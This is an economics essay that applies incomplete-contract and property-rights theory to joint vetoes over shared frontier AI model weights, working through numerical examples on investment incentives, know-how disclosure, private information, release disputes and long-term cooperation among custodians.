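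Bel also finds that a joint veto can be better than sole ownership when assets are substitutes, meaning that having one makes it less worthwhile to invest in the other. The veto stops a highly productive party from combining the shared asset with a substitute. Applying this to AI is a guess, but the party might be a company that already has a competitive model of its own, because sole control of the shared model could reduce its interest in improving either one.

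### What the weights are worth to a partner who leaves

In Maskin and Tirole's model, a joint veto causes no loss if neither party has a workable outside option. How close AI custodians are to that position depends partly on their access to chips and staff.

Staff are probably the smaller obstacle. Hart and Moore allow a group to replace missing members by hiring in the market, though the new people will usually be less productive because they haven't learned the relevant skills. A custodian with a full copy could hire engineers who have run other large models. They might need months to learn how this one behaves. That delay would make the custodian's outside option less valuable but wouldn't eliminate it.

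Chips may be harder to replace. If a custodian can rent enough of them, it doesn't need its own data centre, and the weights are worth a lot to it. If it can only get suitable chips from its partner, the weights are worth nothing to it unless it can sell them to somebody with other chips. Preventing that sale is presumably one of the partner's main aims.

Hart and Moore call a party indispensable to an asset if, without that party, the asset has no effect on anyone else's return on investment. They show in Proposition 6 that such a party should own the asset. Suppose that, in the two-custodian example, only B has chips that can run the model. Giving A sole control removes B's veto but leaves the total at 150, because A still needs B's machines and B could switch them off. Giving B sole control removes A's veto and raises the total to 175, provided that B could find another seller for the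 service.

If MacAskill's project broke up, a complete copy of the weights would be very useful to the United States, which would have half of the data centres, and much less useful to New Zealand, unless it could rent many chips. The six-of-nine rule therefore seems likely to reduce the United States' incentive to invest by more than any other country's. The plan also deliberately removes some outside options by limiting training outside the project.

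Even under a joint veto, a custodian keeps another outside option, which is to use rival models that anyone can download. These trail the leading closed models by some months. That lag might not matter for customer service but might be decisive for AI research or cyber operations, so the option's value depends heavily on the intended use.

The two-custodian example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the rival model is good enough to sell services with, and a custodian's skills keep a fraction θ of their value when used with the rival instead of the shared model. Under a joint veto, each custodian's marginal share then rises from one half to (1 + θ)/2. Single ownership is still better for custodians who invest only in skills, but its advantage falls from 25 to 25(1 − θ)². That advantage is about 6 if skills keep half their value and 1 if they keep 80%.

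A good downloadable rival protects a custodian's investment from hold-up only if the investment is in skills that the custodian can take with it. A company that has become good at building legal software on the shared model can probably do similar work with a downloadable one. If it had spent the same money improving the shared weights, it couldn't transfer that improvement to another model.

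## Does a veto make partners share know-how?

Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999), in *Know-how disclosure and incomplete contracts*, find that a joint veto can be best even when partners in a research project invest only in skills, if they must also decide how much know-how to share. One laboratory may know how to stop a large training run from becoming unstable, for example, and it can explain the method to its partner or keep it back. The standard theory leaves out this decision. Without it, a copy of the weights for each custodian, with no vetoes, looks like the best arrangement when custodians invest only in skills and each can hold the weights.

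### Why a partner holds back

In their model, two partners, A and B, need an asset such as a patent, which both can use at once. Each decides how much to invest in its own skills and how much of its know-how to disclose, and a contract can't settle either decision. Disclosure costs nothing and makes the other partner's work more productive, so ideally both would disclose everything.

Let v_A be the value of A's work within the partnership, and w_A what A could earn from the same work if it left and could still use the asset. Both depend on A's investment and on how much B has told A. Define v_B and w_B in the same way, and let b be B's investment. If each partner may use the asset without asking the other, B ends up with

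½(v_A + v_B − w_A + w_B) − b.

By telling A more, B raises both v_A and w_A. B receives half of the increase in v_A but loses half of the increase in w_A, because A can now bargain harder. Rosenkranz and Schmitz assume that w_A rises by more than v_A, because know-how partly substitutes for the person who has it. So B discloses nothing beyond what A picks up anyway. Competition between the partners after a break-up would presumably make them even more secretive, but the result doesn't depend on it.

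Under a joint veto, neither partner can use the asset after a break-up, so w_A and w_B drop out of the formula. Each partner receives half of whatever its know-how adds to the other's work, so both disclose everything. Under single ownership, the owner also discloses everything, because its partner can't use the asset without the owner. The partner discloses nothing, because its know-how would help the owner manage without it.

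The assumption about w_A won't hold for all know-how. Suppose B knows how to interpret the results of a testing system that only B operates. That knowledge is worth more to A while B is still there, so B would share it even without a veto.

### Comparing the three regimes

We can add disclosure to the two-custodian example. Suppose a custodian's investment of e adds 20√e to the joint gain, as before, but 24√e if its partner has disclosed everything. Working alone with the weights, the custodian could create 10√e without its partner's know-how and 18√e with it.

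When each custodian has its own copy of the weights, it keeps half of 20√e and half of 10√e, or 15√e, and invests about 56. If its partner then disclosed everything it knows, the joint gain would rise by 30 and the amount the custodian could earn alone would rise by 60. The partner would gain 15 from the first change and lose 30 from the second, so it doesn't disclose. Under a joint veto, each custodian keeps half of 24√e and invests 36.

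| Arrangement | Who discloses | A invests | B invests | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy each, no veto | nobody | 56 | 56 | 187.5 |
| A alone controls the weights | A | 56 | 36 | 201.75 |
| Joint veto | both | 36 | 36 | 216 |
| Ideal | both | 144 | 144 | 288 |

This reverses the usual ranking of ownership arrangements. When partners have no know-how to disclose, Rosenkranz and Schmitz get the standard result that a joint veto is never better than single ownership. They also find that giving each partner a copy is best of all.

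They also give a condition under which the veto leads to more investment as well as more disclosure. Let v′ and w′ be what a partner's next dollar of investment adds to v and w. The condition, which has to hold for both partners, is

v′ + w′ without disclosure < v′ with full disclosure.

In the example, the custodians would invest more under the veto than with a copy each only if disclosure made each custodian's work more than 50% more productive. It adds only 20%, so they invest less. The veto still produces the larger surplus because each dollar of investment achieves more. Rosenkranz and Schmitz mention this possibility in a footnote. With these figures, the veto is better than a copy each once disclosure adds about 12% to productivity, which seems fairly easy to achieve for partners whose expertise really differs.

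Their formulas also imply a simple way to choose between the regimes. Whether A can use the weights alone affects only how much A invests and whether B is willing to teach A. If B has little to teach, A might as well have free use of the weights, and the same goes for B if A has little to teach. So a joint veto suits partners who both have a lot to teach, and if neither does, each should have a copy. If only one of them has valuable know-how, that partner should be the sole owner. This is probably the usual situation when a leading AI company works with a government that has little experience of training models, and the disclosure argument then gives the government no claim to a veto.

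Even an imperfect veto can have this effect. Suppose that after a break-up each custodian had a 25% chance of getting away with a usable copy. Full disclosure would still add 4√e to the joint gain but only 2√e to the partner's expected outside option, so both would still disclose. In this example, they would stop disclosing only if that chance reached 50%. With a 25% chance, they would also invest more than under a perfect veto, raising the total to about 240. Schmitz's objection in the case of embodied investment, that ownership shares can do better than a veto, therefore seems to apply here too.

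### Dropping the veto later

A custodian can withhold a training method now and explain it later, but once it has explained the method, it can't make its partner forget it. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2001) build a model around this fact in *Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights in Dynamic R&D Alliances*. In it, the best ownership arrangement can change over time, because the one that gets partners to disclose know-how may not be the one that gets the most effort from them. According to Gattai and Natale's summary of the version published in 2003, the partners start with joint control, which brings full disclosure, and later renegotiate so that each can work without the other's consent.

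The figures above show why, if we suppose that the custodians work together for two periods and invest afresh in each.

In the first period, each custodian still has know-how that the other lacks. A joint veto leads both to disclose it, and the surplus is 216. The drawback is low effort, since each invests only 36 and the ideal is 144.

By the second period the partners have already shared their know-how, so the veto only weakens effort. If each custodian now receives a copy of the weights, it keeps half of 24√e plus half of 18√e, which comes to 21√e. Each then invests about 110, and the surplus rises to 283.5, close to the ideal of 288.

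| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy each throughout | 187.5 | 187.5 | 375 |
| Joint veto throughout | 216 | 216 | 432 |
| Joint veto, then a copy each | 216 | 283.5 | 499.5 |

Whether partners share know-how depends partly on how the veto ends. If ending it takes both custodians' consent, each can insist on its share of the extra 67.5, and neither has reason to regret what it disclosed. Suppose instead that the original contract ends the veto on a fixed date. By disclosing in the first period, B gains 12 in that period but loses 6 in the second, when A is in a stronger position. Disclosing is still worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if the second period were more than twice as valuable as the first. Since people expect later AI systems to be worth far more than current ones, an expiry date could discourage partners from sharing know-how from the start.

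This sequence doesn't suit frontier AI well. The second period begins only when the partners have little left to teach each other, which may never happen in a field where methods go out of date within a year or so. Giving each custodian a copy would also end the protection that MacAskill wants from encrypted weights, and the group couldn't take back the copies or the know-how.

### Preparing to leave

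Partners also choose what kind of investment to make. Cai (2003), in *A Theory of Joint Asset Ownership*, distinguishes specific investment, which pays off only within the partnership, from general investment, which also pays off outside it. A partner may make general investments mainly to strengthen its bargaining position, even if it never intends to leave.

For example, suppose each of two custodians has 100 engineer-months to spend. A month of work on the shared model adds $1 million to the joint gain. A month spent preparing to run the model alone adds nothing to the joint gain, but adds $1.5 million to what the custodian could earn after a break-up. If each has a copy, a custodian receives half of either amount, so it earns $500,000 from a month of shared work and $750,000 from a month of preparation. Both therefore spend all their time preparing to leave. Neither gains a bargaining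 advantage, and the joint gain is $200 million lower than if both had worked on the shared model. Under a joint veto, preparing to run the shared model alone earns nothing, so both work on the project.

In this example the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers, which makes them substitutes. Cai finds that joint ownership is then best, as long as the partners stay together, but that the standard result against it applies again if the two kinds of work are complements. They would be complements if, say, engineers who had learned to run a large model without help could also repair the shared one more quickly. A veto would discourage them from learning this, which would make the shared work more expensive. Both descriptions seem plausible for AI, because engineers' time is scarce but much of what they learn on one model helps with the next.

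Gattai and Natale report another objection, from a 2009 paper by Salvaggi. If each partner owns a separate asset and the assets are useless apart, separate ownership, like a veto, removes the reason to make general investments. It can then lead to more specific investment than a veto does, if specialised products have some value to outsiders. Gattai and Natale consider it a strong condition that the assets be useless apart. Separate ownership is even less likely to help custodians of a single set of weights, who can't divide it into separately owned parts.

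A veto over the shared weights also can't stop a custodian from preparing to leave with a different model. It may encourage this, because the veto leaves a rival model as the only outside option worth improving. MacAskill's limit on outside training partly addresses the problem. Without such a limit, the engineers in the example might spend their months on a competing model.

Bel's 2013 article considers partners who bring several intangible assets to a project and exchange rights over them. The partners have joint control if they give each other vetoes and each keeps the right to use the assets within the project. A veto can motivate the partner it constrains, whereas a right of access motivates the partner that receives it. Vetoes have this effect only when the assets are substitutes. Suppose two companies each contribute a method for training models to reason, and either method would do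 nearly as well alone. A company that could leave with both methods would have less reason to become expert in either. If the companies exchange vetoes, neither has that option, and both may invest more.

### Pooling training methods and safety techniques

Suppose two AI companies train a model together. One is unusually good at preparing data, and the other at training models to carry out long tasks. If each will receive a copy, each has reason to do its own part of the work and explain as little as possible. With a shared veto, explaining is less risky for each company because the other can't take the finished model and the lessons elsewhere. A contract can easily cover some of this know-how by requiring a company to hand over its code or a data set. The veto is more useful for things a contract can't list, such as which of 50 failed experiments was worth a second try.

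A veto encourages partners to share know-how only if the know-how is useful mainly with the shared weights. In Rosenkranz and Schmitz's economic model, nobody can earn anything without the asset, so a veto over the asset also controls the use of the know-how. Advice on correcting one AI model's mistakes may come close to meeting this condition. A general training method doesn't, because a partner can apply it to its own model or to one that anyone can download. In the two-custodian example, disclosure stops once a custodian could earn more than half as much with a rival model as with its own copy of the shared one. Training methods are probably both the know-how that partners most want from each other and the know-how that a veto over weights protects least.

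A company may have a reason to share some safety techniques with or without a veto. If it knows how to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon, it would probably want its partner to use the technique even after a break-up, since an attack would harm both of them. But other safety techniques also have commercial value. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell, so companies may guard it like any other training method.

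A threshold rule protects partners less than giving each of them a veto. If Japan disclosed its know-how under the six-of-nine rule, a group of six founders without Japan would become more productive, and so less willing to pay for Japan's cooperation. Japan therefore has more reason to withhold know-how than it would if every founder had a veto.

The argument fails if there is little left to disclose. Once a method is public, the partners know it whatever the ownership arrangement, and a joint veto again ranks last. Much the same happens if know-how spreads through staff. Rosenkranz and Schmitz allow for some know-how that one partner learns from the other's mere presence, and this share could be large when engineers from both companies work in the same office and debug the same training run. An engineer who then takes a job at a third company can use the method there without either custodian's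 consent.

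## Does private information favour a joint veto?

In every example so far, the custodians reach a deal. Each knows what the others could earn by leaving, so nobody makes an offer that the others will refuse. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain without obstacles agree on whatever is best for them as a group, whoever owns the asset. Hart and Moore rely on this result, so their model has no breakdowns in bargaining for a joint veto to prevent.

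Schmitz (2008), in *Joint ownership and the hold-up problem under asymmetric information*, finds that a joint veto can be best when the partners have private information about what each could earn alone. In Gattai and Natale's account of the argument, a partner who has to guess the other's outside option may offer too little, and the talks fail. Both partners foresee this and invest less. Under a joint veto, neither can use the asset alone, so they don't have to guess each other's outside option and they reach agreement. The extra investment may outweigh the loss of bargaining strength under the veto.

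### A numerical case

A later model, in Schmitz's *Asymmetric Information and the Property Rights Approach* (2017), is simple enough to illustrate with numbers. It compares only sole ownership by one party with sole ownership by the other, but its formulas extend easily to a joint veto.

Custodians A and B can earn $100 million together from a model. A can also learn skills that add $i million to this, at a cost of $i²/200 million, but the skills are worthless without B. Whoever owns the weights has a 40% chance of being able to earn $100 million alone, and otherwise can earn nothing alone. Only the owner learns which is true. A coin toss then decides which custodian makes a single final offer.

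If both parties knew the owner's outside option, the offer would match it and they would always agree. A would keep half of each extra dollar and add 50, for a total surplus of 137.5, whoever owned the weights.

Now suppose that A owns the weights and only A knows its outside option. A still adds 50, so the joint gain is 150. If B makes the offer, it can offer A 100, which A will certainly accept, and keep 50. Or it can offer nothing, which A will accept 60% of the time, and keep 90 on average. B therefore offers nothing. If A has a good alternative, it refuses and earns 100 alone, so together they lose 50. Overall, B makes the offer and A refuses one time in five, so the average loss is 10.

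If B owns the weights, A is tempted to make a low offer. A then gains from its skills only when B accepts, so A also invests less.

| Arrangement | Value A's skills add | Chance of no deal | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns the weights | 50 | 20% | 127.5 |
| B owns the weights | 30 | 20% | 119.5 |
| Joint veto | 50 | 0% | 137.5 |
| Ideal | 100 | 0% | 150 |

The veto's advantage over ownership by A depends on p, the chance that A could do well alone. With these figures, the advantage is 25p, but only while p is below about 45%. Above that level, A has a reason to invest more, because a larger joint gain makes B less willing to risk a refusal. At p = 50%, A adds the ideal 100, B makes the generous offer, and ownership by A produces the full 150. Once p reaches two thirds, B makes the generous offer without any extra investment, and ownership by A does as well as the veto.

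Private information favours the veto mainly when outside options are uncertain and probably poor. In MacAskill's project, the other founders might risk making a low offer to New Zealand, but they would probably not risk it with the United States, which could clearly do well with a full copy of the weights.

The example also favours the veto because A's skills are worthless without B. If A could use a portion of those skills in a good alternative when it has one, single ownership would regain its usual advantage in encouraging investment. With p at 40%, the veto would then remain better only if that portion were below about 58%.

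### When separation is cheap

Matouschek (2004), in *Ex Post Inefficiencies in a Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, sets investment aside and looks for the ownership structure that minimises losses from inefficient bargaining. These losses depend on the sum of the parties' outside options. If the sum is low, the parties bargain less aggressively and complete more of the deals worth making, but they lose more when a deal fails. Matouschek concludes that joint ownership is best when the parties expect large gains from working together, and some form of sole ownership is best when they expect small gains.

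For example, suppose two custodians earn $100 million between them if they agree, and a joint veto cuts the chance that they fail to agree from 20% to 10% but leaves them with nothing if they do fail. If they could earn $20 million between them after a failure under single ownership, they expect $84 million without the veto and $90 million with it. If they could earn $60 million, they expect $92 million without the veto, so the veto makes them worse off.

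Low outside options can also lead the parties to trade "too often", as Matouschek puts it. Two custodians might keep running a mediocre joint service because the veto makes separation worthless, even though one of them could have done better with the weights alone. Matouschek finds that the main result still holds when the parties can also choose their bargaining procedure in advance, but only if they can't use a lottery to decide who owns the asset.

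### Paying to find out

A custodian may spend money to discover its own outside option. Citing a 2006 paper by Schmitz, Gattai and Natale write that joint control can prevent this waste.

In the numerical case, suppose A owns the weights and nobody yet knows whether it could manage without B. If B makes the offer, it offers A 40, the average of what A could earn alone, and A accepts. If A had secretly found out whether it could manage alone, it would accept the 40 only when it couldn't, and would otherwise leave and earn 100. A would then earn 64 on average, so it would pay up to 24 for the information. Finding out would add nothing to the joint gain and would make the talks fail 40% of the time.

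Under a joint veto, A has no reason to commission the study, since it couldn't act on the answer. A might still pay to test how well a downloadable rival would serve its customers. *Incomplete Contracts, Limited Liability, and the Optimality of Joint Ownership* makes a related argument that joint ownership can avoid wasteful efforts to capture a larger share in research projects where one party has little wealth.

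### The cost of opening talks

Talks can also fail to start. In *Transaction costs and the property rights approach*, Müller and Schmitz (2016) assume that each party must pay a fixed cost before bargaining can begin, for instance to research the law or arrange a meeting. Once talks begin in their model, everyone has the same information and the talks always succeed.

Suppose an AI company and a government would together earn $100 million if they reached an agreement. Without one, the company would earn $60 million if it owned the weights, and the government would earn $40 million if it owned them. Preparing for talks costs the company $1 million and the government $35 million, because several ministries have to review the proposal. They split the extra earnings from an agreement equally.

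If the company owns the weights, an agreement adds 40. The government's half is 20, which is less than its costs, so it doesn't prepare and the total is 60. If the government owns the weights, its half is 30, but it still doesn't prepare, and the total is 40. Under a joint veto, an agreement adds the full 100, each side gets half, and both prepare. The total after costs is 64, the highest of the three, because failing to agree would be so bad for both sides.

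This depends on the costs being unequal. Müller and Schmitz find that if the two parties have equal costs, equal bargaining power and no investments to make, ownership by the party with the better outside option always does at least as well as a joint veto. When that party can also invest, a joint veto can be uniquely best even with equal costs, but perhaps only within a narrow range of costs. For example, suppose the joint gain is 100, the outside options are 10 and 5, and an investment costing 12.5 raises the joint gain by half. By their formulas, the veto is then uniquely best only if preparation costs each party between 60 and 62.5.

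The argument also weakens as the number of vetoes grows. If nine custodians shared a gain of 100 equally, each would get about 11, and a government that had to spend 35 on preparation would not take part. Its absence would block the other eight.

Gattai and Natale describe a similar benefit in Hart's 2009 work, which involves neither secrets nor fixed costs. In that work, the parties agree a price early but may reopen it later if one gets a much better outside offer. Reopening the price sours the relationship, and they help each other less afterwards. For example, a custodian might demand cheaper computing from its partner after chip rental prices fell. Under a joint veto, it couldn't take the weights to a cheaper supplier, so it would have less reason to reopen the price.

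### When the custodians disagree about the release

A joint veto can prevent a custodian from earning anything alone with the weights. But each custodian still has a private opinion of how valuable or dangerous a release would be, and the veto lets them block a release based on that opinion.

Suppose A wants to release the weights, which would harm B. A's gain and B's harm could each be anything from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely, and each custodian knows only its own figure. Release would benefit the pair whenever the gain exceeded the harm, which is half the time. Under a joint veto, A has to pay for B's consent. If A makes a single final offer, its best offer is half its own gain, since a higher one is more likely to be accepted but leaves A with less. If A's gain is 60 and B's harm is 40, A offers 30 and B refuses, although release would have made the pair 20 better off.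 Half of the releases that would benefit the pair fail in this way.

Further rounds of bargaining might rescue some of them, but only after a delay, because B may refuse offers it could accept in order to persuade A that B's harm is high.

A better procedure can't fully solve this problem. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side has private information and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every good deal without outside money. If A's payment rose with the gain it reported, A would report too little. To keep A honest, the payment must be the smallest gain that would still have justified the release, which is 40 here. For the same reason, B must receive the largest harm at which the release would still have been justified, which is 60. The shortfall is 20, the entire net benefit of the release,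 and a similar shortfall arises in every successful deal. In this example, the best procedure that needs no outside money approves a release only if the gain exceeds the harm by at least 25, which is true 28% of the time.

*Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2016) extends the impossibility result to a wide class of settings and property rights. One of its conditions is that a party has a possible type, meaning a version of its private information, whose participation wouldn't change the best decision and which would be the worst type for the others to face if it stayed out. A custodian that expects enormous harm from a release seems to fit, because the group shouldn't release the weights over its objection and, under a veto, couldn't release them if it walked away.

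Under sole control, private information can instead let harmful releases go ahead. In the earlier example, a release would earn A 30 and cost B 50, so B paid A not to go ahead. If B doesn't know A's gain and can make only one offer, it does best to offer half its own harm, or 25. A turns this down and releases the weights. With the same spread of gains and harms as before, the average loss is about 4 under either arrangement, but under the veto it comes from good releases that are blocked. Since a release is permanent and a refusal isn't, the veto's errors are probably preferable. This defence is weaker for a veto over running the model, because a month of lost medical research can't be recovered either.

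*Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information* (Schmitz, 2021) considers a project that both parties may value, such as safety work that protects two countries. Suppose each government contributes work worth $100 million to any government that cares about the result. Each has a 75% chance of caring, and only it knows whether it does. A government that cares may demand payment from one that turns out not to, and the talks then fail. A single owner can still use its own contribution, so only the other government's contribution is at risk, and the average loss is about $19 million. If the model is extended to a joint veto, both contributions are at risk and the average loss doubles.

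### What developers and states are likely to know

Custodians of a frontier model would probably have secrets of several kinds, and a veto would affect them differently.

| Private knowledge | Likely holder | What it concerns | Probable effect of a joint veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it could run the shared model alone | Developer or state | Outside option with the shared weights | Agreement more likely |
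| How good its own unreleased model is | Developer | Outside option without the shared weights | Little change |
| Undisclosed results of safety tests | Developer | Danger of running or releasing the model | Refusals and delay |
| Secret intelligence about likely attackers | State | Danger of release | Refusals and delay |
| Planned military uses | State | Value of running the model | Refusals and delay |

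Schmitz's 2008 argument applies clearly only to the first row. That row matters less if everyone can see who has the chips, and chips are harder to hide than test results.

A further problem arises when a developer's private test results show how a release would affect its partners. Jehiel and Pauzner (2006), in *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values*, study a similar imbalance in the break-up of a partnership, where only one partner knows what the asset is worth to each of them. Suppose a developer would gain 40 from releasing a model. Its tests show whether the release would harm a partner state by 10 or by 90, and the state considers these equally likely. The developer would ask for consent in either case, so the state learns nothing from the request. The state refuses because it expects a harm of 50 and the developer can't pay it more than 40. Half the time, the state blocks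 a release that would have left the two of them 30 better off in total, even though it didn't misjudge the evidence it had.

The developer can often solve this problem by showing its test results. A developer with good results has a strong reason to show them, so the state can treat silence as a sign of bad results. But the state must also be able to check that the developer ran suitable tests and didn't leave out the worst results.

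A state with secret intelligence may have no such remedy. If an informant has told it that a terrorist group is waiting for the weights, the state can't prove this to eight other governments and a company without putting the informant at risk. It can only refuse, and its partners can't easily tell whether it fears an attack or wants a larger payment.

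## Does a long-term relationship favour a joint veto?

The custodians in the earlier examples invest once, bargain once and never deal with each other again. Partners in a frontier AI project would probably build a series of models together, so each could respond later to how the others behave now. Hart deliberately left this out of his theory. Gattai and Natale report that he accepted that reputation can lead parties to good outcomes, but wanted to study cases where it isn't strong enough to prevent all opportunism. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2002), in *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership*, found that ownership still matters when reputation partly restrains opportunism. A joint veto can then be the best arrangement for a long-term relationship because it is the worst one for a single dealing.

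### Keeping a promise that no court enforces

Suppose custodians A and B meet again for every new model and agree to each invest the ideal 100 every time. A court can't enforce this promise, but the custodians might be able to sustain it with a trigger strategy. Each invests 100 for as long as the other does, and after the first breach each goes back permanently to investing whatever suits it individually.

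Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives one round later. It reflects both interest and the chance that there won't be another round. With interest of 10% a round and a 10% chance that the partnership ends, δ is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

Under a joint veto, each custodian ends up with 100 a round if both invest 100. If A cuts its investment to 25 while B still invests 100, A ends up with 125 in that round. From then on, both invest 25 and each ends up with 75. A therefore gains 25 once and loses 25 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth 25δ/(1 − δ) today, which is enough to deter A if δ is at least 0.5.

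If A alone controls the weights, it has reason to invest 100 anyway, and only B has to be persuaded. B would net 25 by investing 25 but nothing by investing 100, so A has to pay B at least 25 a round on top of their usual bargain. A will pay up to 50δ, since it would lose 50 in every later round if B went back to investing 25. They can therefore agree on a payment only if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as under the veto.

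Blonski and Spagnolo (2002), in *Relational Contracts and Property Rights*, give a general formula for the lowest workable δ when the parties can make such side payments:

δ = (C − P)/(C − F).

P is the total surplus when both parties cooperate, and F is the total after cooperation has broken down. C is the sum of what each party would get by cheating while the other still cooperated. In the example, the formula gives (250 − 200)/(250 − 150) = 0.5 for the veto and (225 − 200)/(225 − 175) = 0.5 for single ownership.

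### Temptation and punishment

The veto doubles the total temptation to cheat, from 25 to 50, because each custodian can take half of what its partner's full investment creates while saving on its own investment. It also doubles the punishment, from 25 to 50 a round, because the custodians fall back on a worse arrangement. With the investment function 20√e, the two effects cancel exactly. Blonski and Spagnolo find that they also cancel in several models that use this kind of function, which economists often choose because it keeps the algebra simple.

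With other functions, the result depends on how strongly investment responds to a custodian's share. Halonen-Akatwijuka finds that joint ownership is best when the response is weak. In the table, the ideal investment is always 100, and A's skills are half as useful with another operator, so A keeps 75 cents of each extra dollar it creates when it owns the weights. (If A kept the whole dollar, the two arrangements would tie for every function.)

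| Value created by investing e | Part of the ideal value that a custodian creates with a half share | Lowest δ, joint veto | Lowest δ, A owns the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150(e/100)^(2/3) | 25% | 0.556 | 0.548 |
| 20√e | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 300(e/100)^(1/3) | 71% | 0.471 | 0.474 |

So the veto is better if a custodian that keeps half of the value it creates would still create more than half of the ideal value. That might be true of a laboratory whose engineers work hard mainly out of professional pride, but it probably isn't true of a company that can easily move its best people to another product.

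But with custodians as similar as these, the veto's lead stays below one percentage point even if investment hardly responds to shares. Patience also matters more than ownership here. In *Reputation and allocation of ownership*, an earlier version of the same work, Halonen (1995) notes that ownership stops mattering once the parties are very patient. At a δ of 0.82, the custodians in all three rows can reach the ideal under either arrangement. A long relationship therefore does more to remove the investment argument against a veto than to provide an argument for one.

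### When single ownership is the harsher threat

Halonen-Akatwijuka's reasoning depends on a joint veto being the worst arrangement for a one-off deal. The earlier cases of embodied investment and preparing to leave show that it isn't always the worst.

Suppose, in the last row of the table, that all of B's work stays in the weights and A keeps every dollar it creates. If A and B deal only once, A's ownership now produces only 200, because B invests nothing, while the veto produces about 354. A long relationship instead favours single ownership, because a return to it is now the harsher punishment. Cooperation needs a δ of only 0.333 under single ownership, compared with 0.471 under the veto. The arguments for a veto from embodied investment and from long relationships can therefore work against each other.

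*Partnerships based on Joint Ownership* (Blonski and Herbold, 2024) makes a similar point with an example in which one partner chooses how much to invest and the other is needed only for trade. If the investor can't spend money on improving his position outside the partnership, a single deal produces 14 under a veto and 16 if he owns the asset. By Halonen-Akatwijuka's test, the veto then needs a δ of 0.4 and single ownership needs 0.5. If this wasteful spending is possible, the investor does it when he owns the asset, and the total under his ownership falls to 11. Single ownership then needs a δ of only 0.25, while the veto still needs 0.4.

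Blonski and Herbold conclude that her mechanism holds in her setting but not in general. This seems right, and it matters wherever custodians may be preparing to leave.

### What happens after a breach

Trigger strategies also assume that partners who have fallen out will keep an arrangement that makes them both poorer. In the original two-custodian example, they could give A sole control and raise the total from 150 to 175. If they can do this at no cost, the punishment for breaking cooperation under the veto is weaker, and cooperation needs a δ of 50/75, or about 0.67. Single ownership still needs 0.5. Halonen-Akatwijuka accepts that renegotiation softens the punishment, but still finds joint ownership best in a wide range of cases.

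Blonski and Spagnolo argue that the partners would do better to change their strategy. They propose that a partner that cheats should pay compensation at the start of the next round, after which both cooperate again. If the cheat refuses, the other partner stops cooperating until the cheat pays. With a δ of 0.5, a custodian under the veto would pay up to 50 to restore cooperation, because it would otherwise lose 25 in that round and every later one. A payment of 50 next round is worth 25 today, which is what the custodian gained by cheating. Since cooperation resumes, the partners have nothing to gain from changing ownership, and the threshold for the veto returns to 0.5.

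Compensation also has a practical advantage. When a training run fails, partners may not be able to tell bad luck from poor effort, and a permanent breakdown would be a very harmful response to a mistake. But Blonski and Spagnolo concede that rebuilding trust may be harder than reassigning ownership, which needs only a new contract. Two companies might settle for a payment and carry on, but it is less clear that two governments would after one had caught the other holding back its best engineers.

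*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Yavuz, 2007) reaches a more limited conclusion by assuming that poor work also damages the partners' reputation with customers. To restore it, the partners have to make a good product and sell it for a while at the low price customers expect to pay for a bad one. Very impatient partners never cooperate, so the ordinary result for a single dealing applies. Very patient partners think the reputation is worth repairing, so they resume cooperating even after a breach. The veto then cannot deter cheating by making a lasting breakdown worse, and single ownership is better because it leaves less to gain from cheating.

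Between these extremes, partners care enough about the future to cooperate but not enough to repair the damage. A joint veto can be best only in this middle range, and only if renegotiating ownership is costly. So in Yavuz's model, more patience can weaken the case for a veto.

Blonski and Herbold instead assume that partners separate after a breach and look for others to work with, while a jointly owned asset remains unassigned until they agree who gets it. The more assets they have to negotiate over, the more a separation costs, and the less likely either partner is to provoke one. On this account, the veto deters breaches by making separation costly, and it needn't be a bad arrangement while the partners are together. If that cost is so high that the partners never reassign the asset, and they are patient enough, joint ownership gives them the strongest incentive to cooperate.

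The extreme case is what Blonski and Herbold call a toxic asset. Neither partner will give up control of it for a reasonable price, and each either badly wants it or can't bear the other to have it. The weights of a very powerful model fit this description well, at least for governments that want a veto as protection against dictatorship. The weights in MacAskill's project might stay encrypted for good after a quarrel, and that prospect could keep the founders cooperating. It wouldn't restrain a founder with a secret copy, because the deadlock would harm only the others.

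Blonski and Herbold also consider a project in which one party does all the work and the other promises a bonus. If the party that pays owns everything, it can take the finished product without paying the bonus. A veto prevents this, and in their model it always does at least as well as ownership by the party that pays. If the parties are less patient, ownership by the party that does the work can be better still. On this argument, a government that commissions a model from a laboratory would do better to share control of the weights with the laboratory than to own them outright.

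### Sharing upkeep without vetoes

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis (2020), in *Common Ownership of Public Goods*, compare the veto with free access for all owners. They study upkeep that benefits everyone with access, such as repairing an irrigation canal. Finding and fixing faults in a shared model would be similar. In the earlier example of skills that only their owner could use, giving each party a copy with no veto led to ideal investment. With shared upkeep, however, each party with free access does only as much as its own benefit justifies, so the parties need a long relationship to reach the ideal even without a veto.

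A joint veto does better than free access when investment responds strongly to a party's share, but it needs a weak response to beat single ownership. Free access does better than the veto when the response is weak, the parties are patient and value the asset differently, and they can punish each other only mildly. Punishment seems likely to be mild when everyone depends on the asset. For example, custodians who all use a model in hospitals would probably keep fixing its faults during a quarrel, and might prefer to fine the party that had neglected its part of the work.

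### Dealing over successive models

Short model lifetimes help cooperation because they bring the next round closer. If the earlier 10% interest rate and 10% chance that the relationship ends are both annual, δ is about 0.82 with a new model every year and about 0.37 with one every five years. At 0.37, neither arrangement in the two-custodian example can sustain the ideal investment.

Rising stakes also help. If each model is worth twice as much as the one before, a party that cheats risks larger sums than it gains, and a δ of 0.25 is enough to deter cheating.

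Slow detection has the opposite effect. If B discovers only after two rounds that A has been holding back, A collects its 25 twice before B responds, and the veto needs a δ of about 0.71. A custodian would notice missing chips quickly, because computing time is easy to count, but might take much longer to notice that a partner had sent its second-best researchers.

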